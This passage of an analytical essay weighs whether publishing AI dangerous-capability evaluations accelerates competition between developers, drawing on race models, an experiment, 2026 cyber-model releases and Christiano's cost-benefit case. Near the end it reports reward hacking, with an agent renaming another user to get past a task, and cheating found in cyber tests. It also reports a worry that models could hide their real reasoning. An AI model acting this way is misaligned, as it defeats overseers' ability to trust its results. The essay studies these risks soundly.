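The findings about competition come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these hypotheses failed. They used logistic regression to see what predicted unsafe choices from the second round on. A positive coefficient means higher odds of an unsafe choice. The *p*-value in brackets is the chance of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no relationship.

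| Analysis | Rival's last move was unsafe | Each step ahead of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.863 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.106 (*p* < 0.1) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) |
| With interactions and the player's first move | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model, allowing for differences between groups of players | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

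A coefficient of 0.607 means that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move. The coefficient is positive in every row, but it is less than half as large in the last row, perhaps because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout.

The effect of position is much less robust. It is barely statistically significant in one of the two versions with interactions, and it has the opposite sign in the simplest analysis. The estimate of −0.296 applies only when both players had just made safe moves. After a player's own unsafe move and a safe move by the rival, the estimate becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another unsafe move. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development.

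The experiment also can't show the effect of disclosure, because every player could see their rival's last move, accumulated risk and progress. A follow-up could hide the rival's moves in some pairs and the rival's progress in others.

### Why the conclusions differ

Publishing a score can do harm when developers choose only once, but the same score can help when they can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that learns its rival is close can protect its position only by cutting its own precautions. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can infer from two scores a few months apart how fast a rival is moving, and adjust their own restraint accordingly. However, this second model leaves out part of the danger, because it assumes that safety improves independently of what firms do, so no firm can skimp on it.

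News of a rival's rank therefore has different effects from news of its conduct. A leaderboard shows who is ahead and by how much, which can cause trouble if the gap is small and the prize is large. An evaluator's report that a firm has kept to an agreed pace, or that it tested a model before using it, is news of conduct. The experiment suggests that such news can spread caution as well as recklessness, because people who had just seen a safe move were more likely to make one themselves than people who had just seen an unsafe move.

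Who suffers from a disaster also matters. The firms that pace do so because a disaster would end their own profits as well as their rival's. Armstrong's teams would also share a disaster, but at *e* = 1 they would lose just as much if a rival succeeded, so the shared risk gives them no reason to hold back. In the experiment, only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback.

Many dangerous capability evaluations concern harm to people outside the industry, for example when criminals use a model to attack hospitals. Unless customers, courts or regulators make the developers pay for that harm, it barely affects their profits. The effective hazard for the developers could then be low enough that they only race, even if the danger to everyone else is high. Pacing is more plausible for dangers that could ruin the developers themselves, such as an AI system that nobody can control.

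None of the models covers acceleration through new investment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a maximum speed and development costs them nothing, so a surprising result can't attract extra money. The model does show how much firms' speed can depend on whether they trust each other. In the invented example, firms that race advance twice as fast as firms that pace.

| Work | What could become public | When disclosure helps | When disclosure harms | Kind of disclosure it supports |
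|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's capability, before a single choice | Enmity is limited and cutting corners gains a lot | Enmity is high, or capability matters much more than cutting corners | Sharing between competitors on good terms; otherwise keeping close scores private |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each state's capability, before a single choice | A small lead is worth little | Enmity is high and a small lead nearly decides the race | Credible capability results early in a race; more secrecy near the end |
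| Fudenberg and Koh | Each firm's internal progress, while the race continues | The hazard to the firms is high enough for pacing, but a long lag would tempt them to cheat | Not modelled; transparency has no effect if the hazard is too low | Prompt reports on internal models, for example from evaluators inside the company |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | A rival's moves and progress, which every player saw | Possibly when the rival is acting safely | Possibly when the rival is acting unsafely | Tentatively, evidence of safe conduct; the experiment did not compare disclosure with secrecy |

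## How rivals, investors and governments have reacted to published results

Real companies' reactions are harder to trace than those in a race model, where equations determine them. Companies seldom explain their reactions, and a product that comes out a week after a rival's announcement may have taken a year to prepare. The most useful evidence is a statement from someone involved that a published result was the reason, together with a visible change in behavior. By that standard, one Chinese security company reacted openly to the cyber results of spring 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, mentioned no competitor when it launched three cyber models in the same months.

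### How other developers responded to Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) claimed a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the newsletter article *The Zero-Day Monster*, the company had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-days, including a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

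Independent results followed within a week. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. It expected other developers to build models with similar abilities.

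The table shows what other companies did next.

| Date in 2026 | What followed | Time since April 7 | Did the company give Mythos as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | 7 days | No |
| About April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | About 16 days | Only the order of events is known |
| May 7 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | 30 days | No |
| June 22 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber | 76 days | No |
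| About June 24 | The Chinese company 360 presents two security tools | About 11 weeks | Yes |

Semafor treated GPT-5.4-Cyber as an answer to Mythos in its headline, *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), while NDTV's headline, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber After Anthropic Debuts AI Model Mythos*, gave only the order of events. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the model as preparation for the company's upcoming releases. OpenAI had opened its access programme for defenders in February and had been privately testing Codex Security, a tool that finds and fixes software flaws, since about October 2025.

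The Security Institute's evaluation almost certainly did not prompt the launch. In the same week that Anthropic announced Mythos, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was already working on a restricted cyber model. Anthropic's announcement might have brought the launch forward by days or weeks, especially since a leak in late March had revealed that Mythos existed. Even if it did, much of what OpenAI changed was who could use its model and which requests it would refuse, and neither change makes the most capable systems better at hacking.

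The timing of GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence that OpenAI was not waiting for news from Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the institute reported on April 30 that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs. The difference from Mythos was one run in ten, which could easily be chance. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model, but OpenAI released one in about 16 days. Training a leading model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have developed nearly all of this ability before Anthropic published anything about Mythos.

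According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute saw cyber ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Anthropic also said it had not trained Mythos specifically for security. The two companies were both improving their models' programming, so they reached about the same level of cyber ability at about the same time, much as several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting.

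The June release is a better candidate for acceleration because OpenAI improved the model's cyber skills. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described the preview as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not meant to be much more capable. Six and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced a full version that scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI later reported 30.3% for its newer general model GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for Astra. Specialised training may therefore have produced something close to Astra's result more than two months before Astra came out. This comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed how it ran the test and because a permissive model loses fewer points to refusals.

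OpenAI advertised the June model with a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Sam Altman's launch post, which TestingCatalog reproduces, also claimed state-of-the-art performance on CyberGym. The Ukrainian site InternetUA compared the score with 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 and headlined its article *Відповідь Mythos* (2026), or "The answer to Mythos". Wanting to beat a competitor's published score would explain this advertising well, but OpenAI said it did the work because defenders now find more flaws than they can patch and need help fixing them. Since the company had both motives, the order of events does not show how much Anthropic's results contributed.

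Anthropic gave Google, one of twelve partners, access to Mythos, so Google did not have to rely on published results. Anything Google did in cybersecurity afterwards could have drawn on what its own staff saw the model do.

360, by contrast, stated its reason when its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented two tools at a conference in Beijing, one for finding flaws and another for defending against attacks. He said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to Quartz (2026). He worried that American users of Mythos could examine Chinese systems while China had no way to do the same. OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that he also compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and called on China to develop an equivalent.

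However, 360 had begun before Mythos appeared. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) describes research published on April 22, which found that the company had announced almost 1,000 flaws discovered with AI "in recent months". By June it claimed 3,432, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify either number. Zhou also sells security products, and a comparison with a model as famous as Mythos is good publicity.

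Zhou's plan shows how a follower can react without matching the leader's models. He put Chinese models 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, but did not want to wait for them to catch up. Instead, 360 combines existing models with its own vulnerability data and security expertise. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* describes this approach as agent-based. If it works, it draws unused capability out of models that China already has. The quoted remarks are about Mythos, not the institute's test of it, so Zhou would probably have made the same speech if Anthropic alone had published.

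### Investors and the METR chart

Investors have used a published evaluation more explicitly than OpenAI did. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital told company founders that agents able to work for long periods were "one exponential curve to bet on", and cited METR's time horizons as the evidence. Its essay, *2026*, extrapolates from METR's doubling time of about seven months. If that pace continued, agents would reliably complete tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, tasks that take a year by 2034, and tasks that take a century by 2037. Sequoia therefore urges founders to plan more ambitious products.

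Eight days later, one of the METR study's main authors published a list of ways people over-read it. Several of the points apply to Sequoia's projection, though the list (METR, 2026) does not discuss investors. A 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The author also calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because METR's tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length require collaboration.

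The author still defends the long-run trend and a projection that AI systems will reach a horizon of one working month in about 2030. It is therefore reasonable for Sequoia to bet on rapid improvement, but not to predict when AI systems will manage a century of work. Sequoia also made some allowance for reliability by assuming that current agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes.

Other investors follow the chart. Ben's Bites' *A look at the AI nonprofit METR* summarises a New York Times article that reports the chart's use on Wall Street. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying people were "reading too much into the graph" in a number of ways. Another METR employee, speaking personally, accepted that it is hard to draw attention to time horizons in a period of massive hype without adding to it, but judged the project highly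 beneficial overall.

METR's chart was one of several things that could have persuaded Sequoia. The essay also cites coding agents that had recently become good enough to use. It thanks Noam Brown of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among others, for reviewing drafts, so the firm could ask the laboratories directly. A public chart gives an investor a number to show to a partner or founder who lacks such contacts. The money may mostly go to companies that build agents on existing models, but their work can still make a capability arrive sooner, as the MLE-bench leaderboard suggests.

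The Mythos results led to a more direct argument for spending, based on the evaluation itself. The Security Institute let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt at "The Last Ones". Performance was still improving at that limit. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that companies have a strong incentive to buy as much AI security review as they can, because they must spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. If enough customers agreed, AI companies would earn more from cyber models and could spend more on the next ones, though the argument is not evidence that any customer has changed its budget.

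Investors also reacted to the announcement of Mythos, and shares in five security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by 5% to 11%. A week later Semafor reported that investors were offering to back Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion, more than double its level two months earlier. It suggested that the offers were linked to Mythos but quoted no investor giving that reason. Even if the link is real, the investors were probably responding to the model itself, which would have attracted customers and capital however Anthropic had tested it.

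### Governments and national rankings

*The Zero-Day Monster* says the launch of Mythos caused emergency meetings in Washington and an alliance between rival AI companies, but the article's dates do not support this. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held their call with technology executives the week before the launch. The call could have been a response to the leak in late March, but not to a published evaluation.

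The alliance between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also predated the launch. Bloomberg reported the day before that the three were sharing information about Chinese developers who trained models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of making 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. The American companies were reacting to what they regarded as theft, and would have had the same reason to cooperate if nobody had tested Mythos.

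After the announcement, the US government tried to limit access. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by early May the White House had urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, on national security grounds. In June, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and a more restricted model, Fable 5, to the public, the administration ordered it to take both offline. According to Quartz, the stated reason was a possible jailbreak, a way for users to get round a model's safeguards. The order was thus a response to a suspected weakness in the safeguards, which capability scores do not measure.

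Officials responded to more than benchmark scores. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found that its release met much less political resistance. OpenAI limited the model to vetted defenders and had worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, before release. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale, which may explain part of the difference.

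Governments also publish comparisons that readers can treat as a national ranking. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. If the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, the Chinese models could complete tasks about a third to just over half as long.

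A hospital's security team can use this estimate as a deadline, because an attack that only closely guarded models can carry out today may be possible with a free model in about half a year. The AI Security Institute says it tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and the estimate does help with that. But an American official could also use it to argue that the country must not slow down, and a Chinese official could use it to argue that a little more investment would close the gap.

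In September 2025, the US government's CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found DeepSeek behind, most of all in software engineering and cyber tasks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the findings as evidence of American dominance in AI. In the race models, a large lead gives the country behind less reason to take risks, but only if its leaders believe the gap is too large to close. Zhou thought a gap could be closed even though he called it considerable.

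No government appears to have publicly cited an evaluation as its reason for starting or enlarging an offensive cyber programme. The closest example is Zhou, who sits on China's top political advisory body and described automated discovery of flaws as useful for attack as well as defence, but he was speaking for a company. Because governments keep such programmes secret, the absence of official statements is weak evidence that no evaluation has led a government to start or enlarge one.

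### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

A published result can affect a developer's safeguards through the developer's own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements in a field if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from another.

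An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, but this clause also requires that the model lack comparable safeguards. The institute's results for Mythos were good evidence of dangerous ability, but Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that comparable safeguards were missing. That claim would be easier to make about an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 High in cybersecurity by April 2026. If open models are 4 to 7 months behind, one would reach the same level between August and November, and an official comparison confirming this could help OpenAI justify lighter requirements.

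Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. A test result that shows a rival close behind can therefore remove the commitment to pause. Two months after the change, the institute's tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5 put Anthropic and OpenAI almost level on "The Last Ones".

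If two developers both have a rule like Anthropic's and an evaluator reports that they are level, neither has promised to pause, even if both would prefer a joint pause. This matches the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms may race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly used a rival's published score to relax a safeguard under these rules. The risk is that a score will allow them to do so later, when competition makes it tempting.

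### Delays, pauses and calls for pacing

Evaluations have also led developers to hold models back. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and that it would not release models of that class until it had adequate safeguards. Fable 5, the version it released to the public about two months later, blocks responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026).

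Anthropic restricted access based on what it had learned privately, so this restraint does not depend on publishing test results. The restriction gave defenders two months to repair software before the wider public could use a model of this class. Anthropic kept developing more capable models in the meantime. By the time the public got Fable 5, it had built Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better on cyber benchmarks.

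OpenAI had been restricting access to its cyber models since February, and it continued after April with restrictions similar to Anthropic's. Some journalists described this as following Anthropic's example, but OpenAI did not cite Anthropic when it continued. The evidence for their account is no stronger than the evidence that OpenAI was racing Anthropic.

OpenAI's August pause on some internal Astra work also resulted from a capability assessment. The pause affected development more directly than a delayed release does, even though the company moved much of the computing to other models.

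The 2026 calls for pacing were aimed at the whole industry. In July, computer scientists published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. More than 1,300 people signed it. Dario Amodei made his own call in September and soon had the support of rival companies' heads, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Fudenberg and Koh, who recount these events, also note the objection that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead.

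That objection is a reason to ask what the supporters would give up. A leading company can endorse a slowdown that depends on everyone else agreeing and lose nothing until they do. The endorsements are still useful to rivals, since a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region will slow down only if it expects others to do the same. But an endorsement is much weaker evidence of restraint than a report from an outside evaluator who has seen the company's internal models.

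Capabilities kept rising through the autumn. In November, two months after Altman supported the call, the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the Zero Energy range faster and more cheaply than its predecessor. OpenAI may have started training it before September, so the result does not prove that the company ignored the call. The same caution applies to models that rivals release in the weeks after December 1, when the institute published the Zero Energy results, because most will already have been in training.

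## Weighing faster progress against earlier warning

An evaluation that speeds up AI development by a few weeks may still be worth publishing if it gives people enough warning to act. Christiano argued in 2023 that the warning is usually worth more than the lost time, and he gave rough numbers that readers can replace with their own. Open Philanthropy weighed the same risk that year, decided the benefits were larger, and then gave $25 million in grants for benchmarks of AI agents. Several of the assumptions can now be checked against later events.

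### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of the team that became METR. He wanted the team to share its tasks and evaluation frameworks, the results for particular agents, and detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. He would also share design details that slightly improve on the state of the art if the results are hard to explain without them. The team's first report on GPT-4 and Claude left out the transcripts and the agents' designs, and Christiano thought the team should eventually become much more open.

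Christiano expects most of the benefit to come from correcting people who underestimate AI. A developer that underestimates its own model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. He also expects evidence about dangerous capabilities to be one of the main things that leads governments to act, unless a serious accident happens first. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce risk by "tens of percent", though he says the effect is hard to quantify.

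Christiano thinks information about what models can do helps policy more than it speeds up developers, who already know their models well and are short of chips and staff. Policy in governments and companies depends more on whether people agree about the facts, and a clear public evaluation result can help them agree.

Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing capability information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He shows no calculation behind the ratio. If he is right about the harm, the benefits could be 80% to 90% smaller than he thinks before sharing did more harm than good. He helped start the evaluation team, and he acknowledges that it may look suspicious that all his considerations favour its work. He says he supported the team because he already held these views.

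### The timing argument as a sum

Christiano considers the harm from faster progress so small partly because he expects faster progress now to mean slower progress later. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in the agents built on top of them, as he supposed, a little more money would bring large improvements, and somebody would make those improvements sooner or later. Improvements that people make today are no longer available when investment surges. Christiano argues in a footnote that the world would have been safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on worse computers, because further progress would have been harder to make and easier to regulate.

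He guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents gives back half a day later, though he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guesses that a day when AI systems are very powerful will be about twice as useful as a day now, because researchers will be able to study dangerous behaviour in the laboratory and governments will be paying more attention.

Let *r* be the number of days that come back later for each day of acceleration now, and *v* the value of a later day if one of today's days is worth 1. Speeding up by one day then has a net value of

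*rv* − 1.

Christiano's two guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration neither helps nor hurts. The table shows how the result changes with other guesses, though its first row lies outside his range.

| Days that come back (*r*) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
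| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

If a later day is worth twice as much as an earlier one (*v* = 2), the net effect across his range for *r*, the share of lost time recovered later, runs from losing a full day to gaining most of one. The net effect is a gain only when *r* is greater than 1/*v*. If no time is recovered, the loss is a full day however valuable later days are.

The row with a negative *r* represents momentum. An early success might attract people and money that keep speeding up the field, so that each day lost now leads to more days lost later. Those later days are the valuable ones, so a higher *v* makes this row worse. Christiano thinks the previous ten years of AI count against this view, though he doesn't consider the matter completely straightforward.

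He also points out that *r* must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings everything forward by a day. Neglected areas have a higher *r* than average, and he expects *r* to be well below zero for improvements in computing hardware. His 0.5 was a guess about agents in 2023, when he thought few people were investing in them, so an evaluator can't apply it to every test.

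The sum so far leaves out the warning. Suppose that a publication speeds up development by *a* days and gives a warning worth *w* of today's days. Its total value is

*a*(*rv* − 1) + *w*.

In an invented example, publication speeds up development by 10 days, and each day regained later is worth two days lost now. If *r*, the fraction of lost days regained, is zero, the warning must be worth more than 10 days to justify publishing. If *r* is a quarter, the warning must be worth more than 5 days. At Christiano's guess of a half, any useful warning is enough. At 0.9, the acceleration is worth 8 days, so publishing would be a good idea even if nobody learned anything. Few people would accept that conclusion without much better evidence for *r*, and Christiano himself advises against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

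The warning can also do more harm than good, since a reassuring result may persuade people to relax when they shouldn't. Under Christiano's central guesses, whether the total effect is good or bad depends only on whether the warning does more good than harm.

His ratio of 5 to 10 covers capability information in general. It doesn't come from this calculation, because at his central guesses there is no harm to divide by. He thinks raising investment in AI generally is somewhat harmful, but much less than people fear.

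### What safety researchers thought in 2023

Christiano wrote that small groups shouldn't take risks that most informed people oppose, and that he would become more doubtful about sharing if a majority turned out to oppose it. Some evidence about whether a majority did emerged within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, who was preparing Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks, worried about the unilateralist's curse: when many people could each take a risky step and one is enough to make it happen, the person who takes it will probably be someone who overestimates the benefits.

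Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI. She chose people likely to have their own views, and tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and researchers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. Thirty replied. Eleven were positive about the funding, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 in favour would still have been a majority of the 47.

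Their first instincts were less favourable, with 16 liking the proposal and 11 feeling torn. Cotra had also told them that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. Her opinion may have influenced some of them, although 25 of the 30 rated their views as largely independent.

Cotra asked the people she surveyed to ignore what else the money could do. Daniel Kokotajlo was as confident in his positive answer as he gets on such questions, but he still saw about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. The respondents who agreed to be named also included Christiano, who is married to Cotra, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in its call. Christiano's essay and Cotra's survey are therefore less independent than they look. The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the consensus of her field, but it does little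 to show that the consensus was right.

Cotra asked about measuring the abilities of AI agents in general, which includes more than dangerous capability evaluations. Jonathan Uesato, another respondent, was even more confident that dangerous capability evaluations do good, because they focus on safety and have less to do with overall progress. That seems more plausible for biological weapons than for cyberattack and automated research, since companies also want AI to have the abilities those two require.

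### Whether anyone could act on a warning

Nate Soares of MIRI answered that he had no idea whether the funding would do good. He accepted that people probably need to see what AI systems can do, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. Even accurate evaluations might not help, because he saw no workable plan for what to do once they found dangerous capabilities. He predicted that developers would either train their models against the tools meant to reveal danger and carry on, or realise they were in deep trouble and stop. If they would have to stop anyway, he preferred to put the effort into hard limits on capabilities now. Evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

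Soares's objection concerns *w*, and it would apply even if publishing had no effect on speed. Suppose Christiano's ratio is based on a 50% chance that people respond sensibly to a warning. The benefits would then stop exceeding the costs once that chance fell to 10% if the ratio is 5, or to 5% if the ratio is 10. Soares thinks there is probably nothing to do, which would put the chance around that range, and a false sense of security would make the result worse.

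Cotra later outlined a rough plan in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. If people learn that AI has almost fully automated research at a leading company, she said, they should move as much of that AI labour as possible from building more capable systems to protective work, including defences against later generations of AI. She hopes for a window of perhaps six to 18 months in which companies could agree to do this. She admits that a company that did it alone would risk losing its lead, so the plan depends on coordination. In race models, companies coordinate in this way only when each expects the others to hold back.

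Soares could fairly reply that a plan is not yet workable if companies have no individual reason to follow it. Developers did respond to dangerous results in 2026 by restricting models and pausing some work. But they acted mainly on tests they had run privately, and their models kept improving.

Others think poor warnings call for better measurement. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan assumes there will be clear signs if AI is becoming dangerous much faster than he expects. If that happens without clear signs, he says, the most likely reason is that people weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement. Narayanan is much less worried about AI than Soares, but both would expect a poorly chosen test to falsely reassure people. They disagree about whether a well-chosen test would change what developers do.

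### Paying for tests without paying for better agents

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive in Cotra's survey but said a lot depended on how much research on leading-edge agents the money would fund or encourage. He thought paying $5 million to train language models on many different games would be bad, but training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine.

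Open Philanthropy's rules addressed part of this problem. Applicants had to produce a set of tasks and results for at least one agent, and projects that mainly aimed to design better agents were not eligible. Open Philanthropy accepted that some researchers might improve agents incidentally, because they needed a decent one to show what existing models could do. In a webinar for applicants, Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy said he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. The rules could not control how others used a new benchmark, so they did not address Habryka's concern about encouraging agent research.

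An online critic objected to two of the grants for this reason. Open Philanthropy gave $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* dates the grant to March 2024. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, which develops the open-source software agent OpenHands (first named OpenDevin). Open Philanthropy gave another $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who describes his goal as building intelligent agents. The critic asked whether money meant for safety was paying people to advance the systems it was supposed to help monitor, and wanted more openness about where the money went.

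Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied, thought it could make sense to fund someone's useful work even if they also do harmful work. Money for a benchmark might subsidise the rest of a laboratory, but it might also draw attention away from building agents, and a funder can easily tell whether a benchmark is any good. He doubted that one more benchmark would give developers much to aim at, since they would otherwise aim at a comparable one, but he thought it might offer something new to outsiders following progress. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected that most such benchmarks are underwhelming. Another person who replied valued the grants as a way to attract academics to safety research, and thought they would be worth the money if they brought in ten people, but probably not if they brought in one.

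The work from Neubig's group supports parts of both positions. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) describes 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where an agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages simulated colleagues. The paper acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks and graders, and the team used existing programs for the agents, mainly OpenHands. This suggests that most of the effort went into measurement, as Nadeau had expected.

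But the team released the whole environment, which others can reset and run on their own computers, with graders that give partial credit. Those features also make a test useful for training models. Xu and colleagues say their results should serve as a baseline for developing both language models and agents. They also found that models did better on software engineering than on administrative and financial tasks that many people would find easier. They suggest that developers have concentrated on programming partly because of high-profile benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which Narasimhan co-wrote, and partly because so much public code is available for training. If they are right about the benchmarks, their own benchmark could help turn developers' attention to office work.

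The direct subsidy matters less. The company, now also called OpenHands, has since raised $18.8 million from investors. The Carnegie Mellon grant equals about 3% of that sum, even counting the whole grant as help for the company. OpenHands' *We’ve Just Raised $18.8M to Build the Open Standard* reports that about a third of the company's engineers work on advancing coding agents. Together, the two disputed grants made up about 6% of the money Open Philanthropy gave under the call. The call also funded Cybench, a hacking test that developers now use in many standard evaluations.

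### Whether agents stayed readable

Christiano was relaxed about speeding up agents for a reason not counted in the sum. He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they work through steps that people can read and understand. If better agent programs let people reach a given level of ability with weaker models, it should be easier to see what the whole system is doing and why. He also guessed that agents could become about as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend.

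Habryka disagreed in an online discussion of the essay. He expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding a model for the outcome of a whole task and letting it learn whatever steps lead there. He thought this would be among the worst ways for AI to develop, because such agents would be hard to check. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to what agents could do.

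In 2026 the structure around an agent's model was still easy to follow. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, describes a loop in which a model reads its instructions and the state of its workspace, thinks, takes an action and starts again. In many versions the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best. But developers have often trained the model itself by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Rein worries that a future model's written reasoning could look safe while the model does its real reasoning where nobody can read it.

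Results from TheAgentCompany also give only limited support to the idea that progress would come from dividing up the work. With the same model, GPT-4o, a single OpenHands agent completed 8.6% of the tasks, while a team of cooperating agents called OWL completed 4.0%. OWL's main agent handed web browsing to a specialist that often ran out of steps, and the next attempt failed to resume where it had stopped. One of OpenHands' founders led the comparison. OpenHands completed 30.3% with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though that test also used a newer version of OpenHands. Better agent programs can still matter a great deal, as shown by the 16-point gain on MLE-bench with the same model. But Habryka was right that developers would adopt end-to-end training much more than Christiano expected.

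Reward hacking also appeared early. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an agent couldn't find the right person to question on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's. More recently, the AI Security Institute found cheating in its cyber tests. The safety benefit that Christiano expected from faster progress on agents therefore looks smaller now than it did in 2023.

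### How the sum has changed
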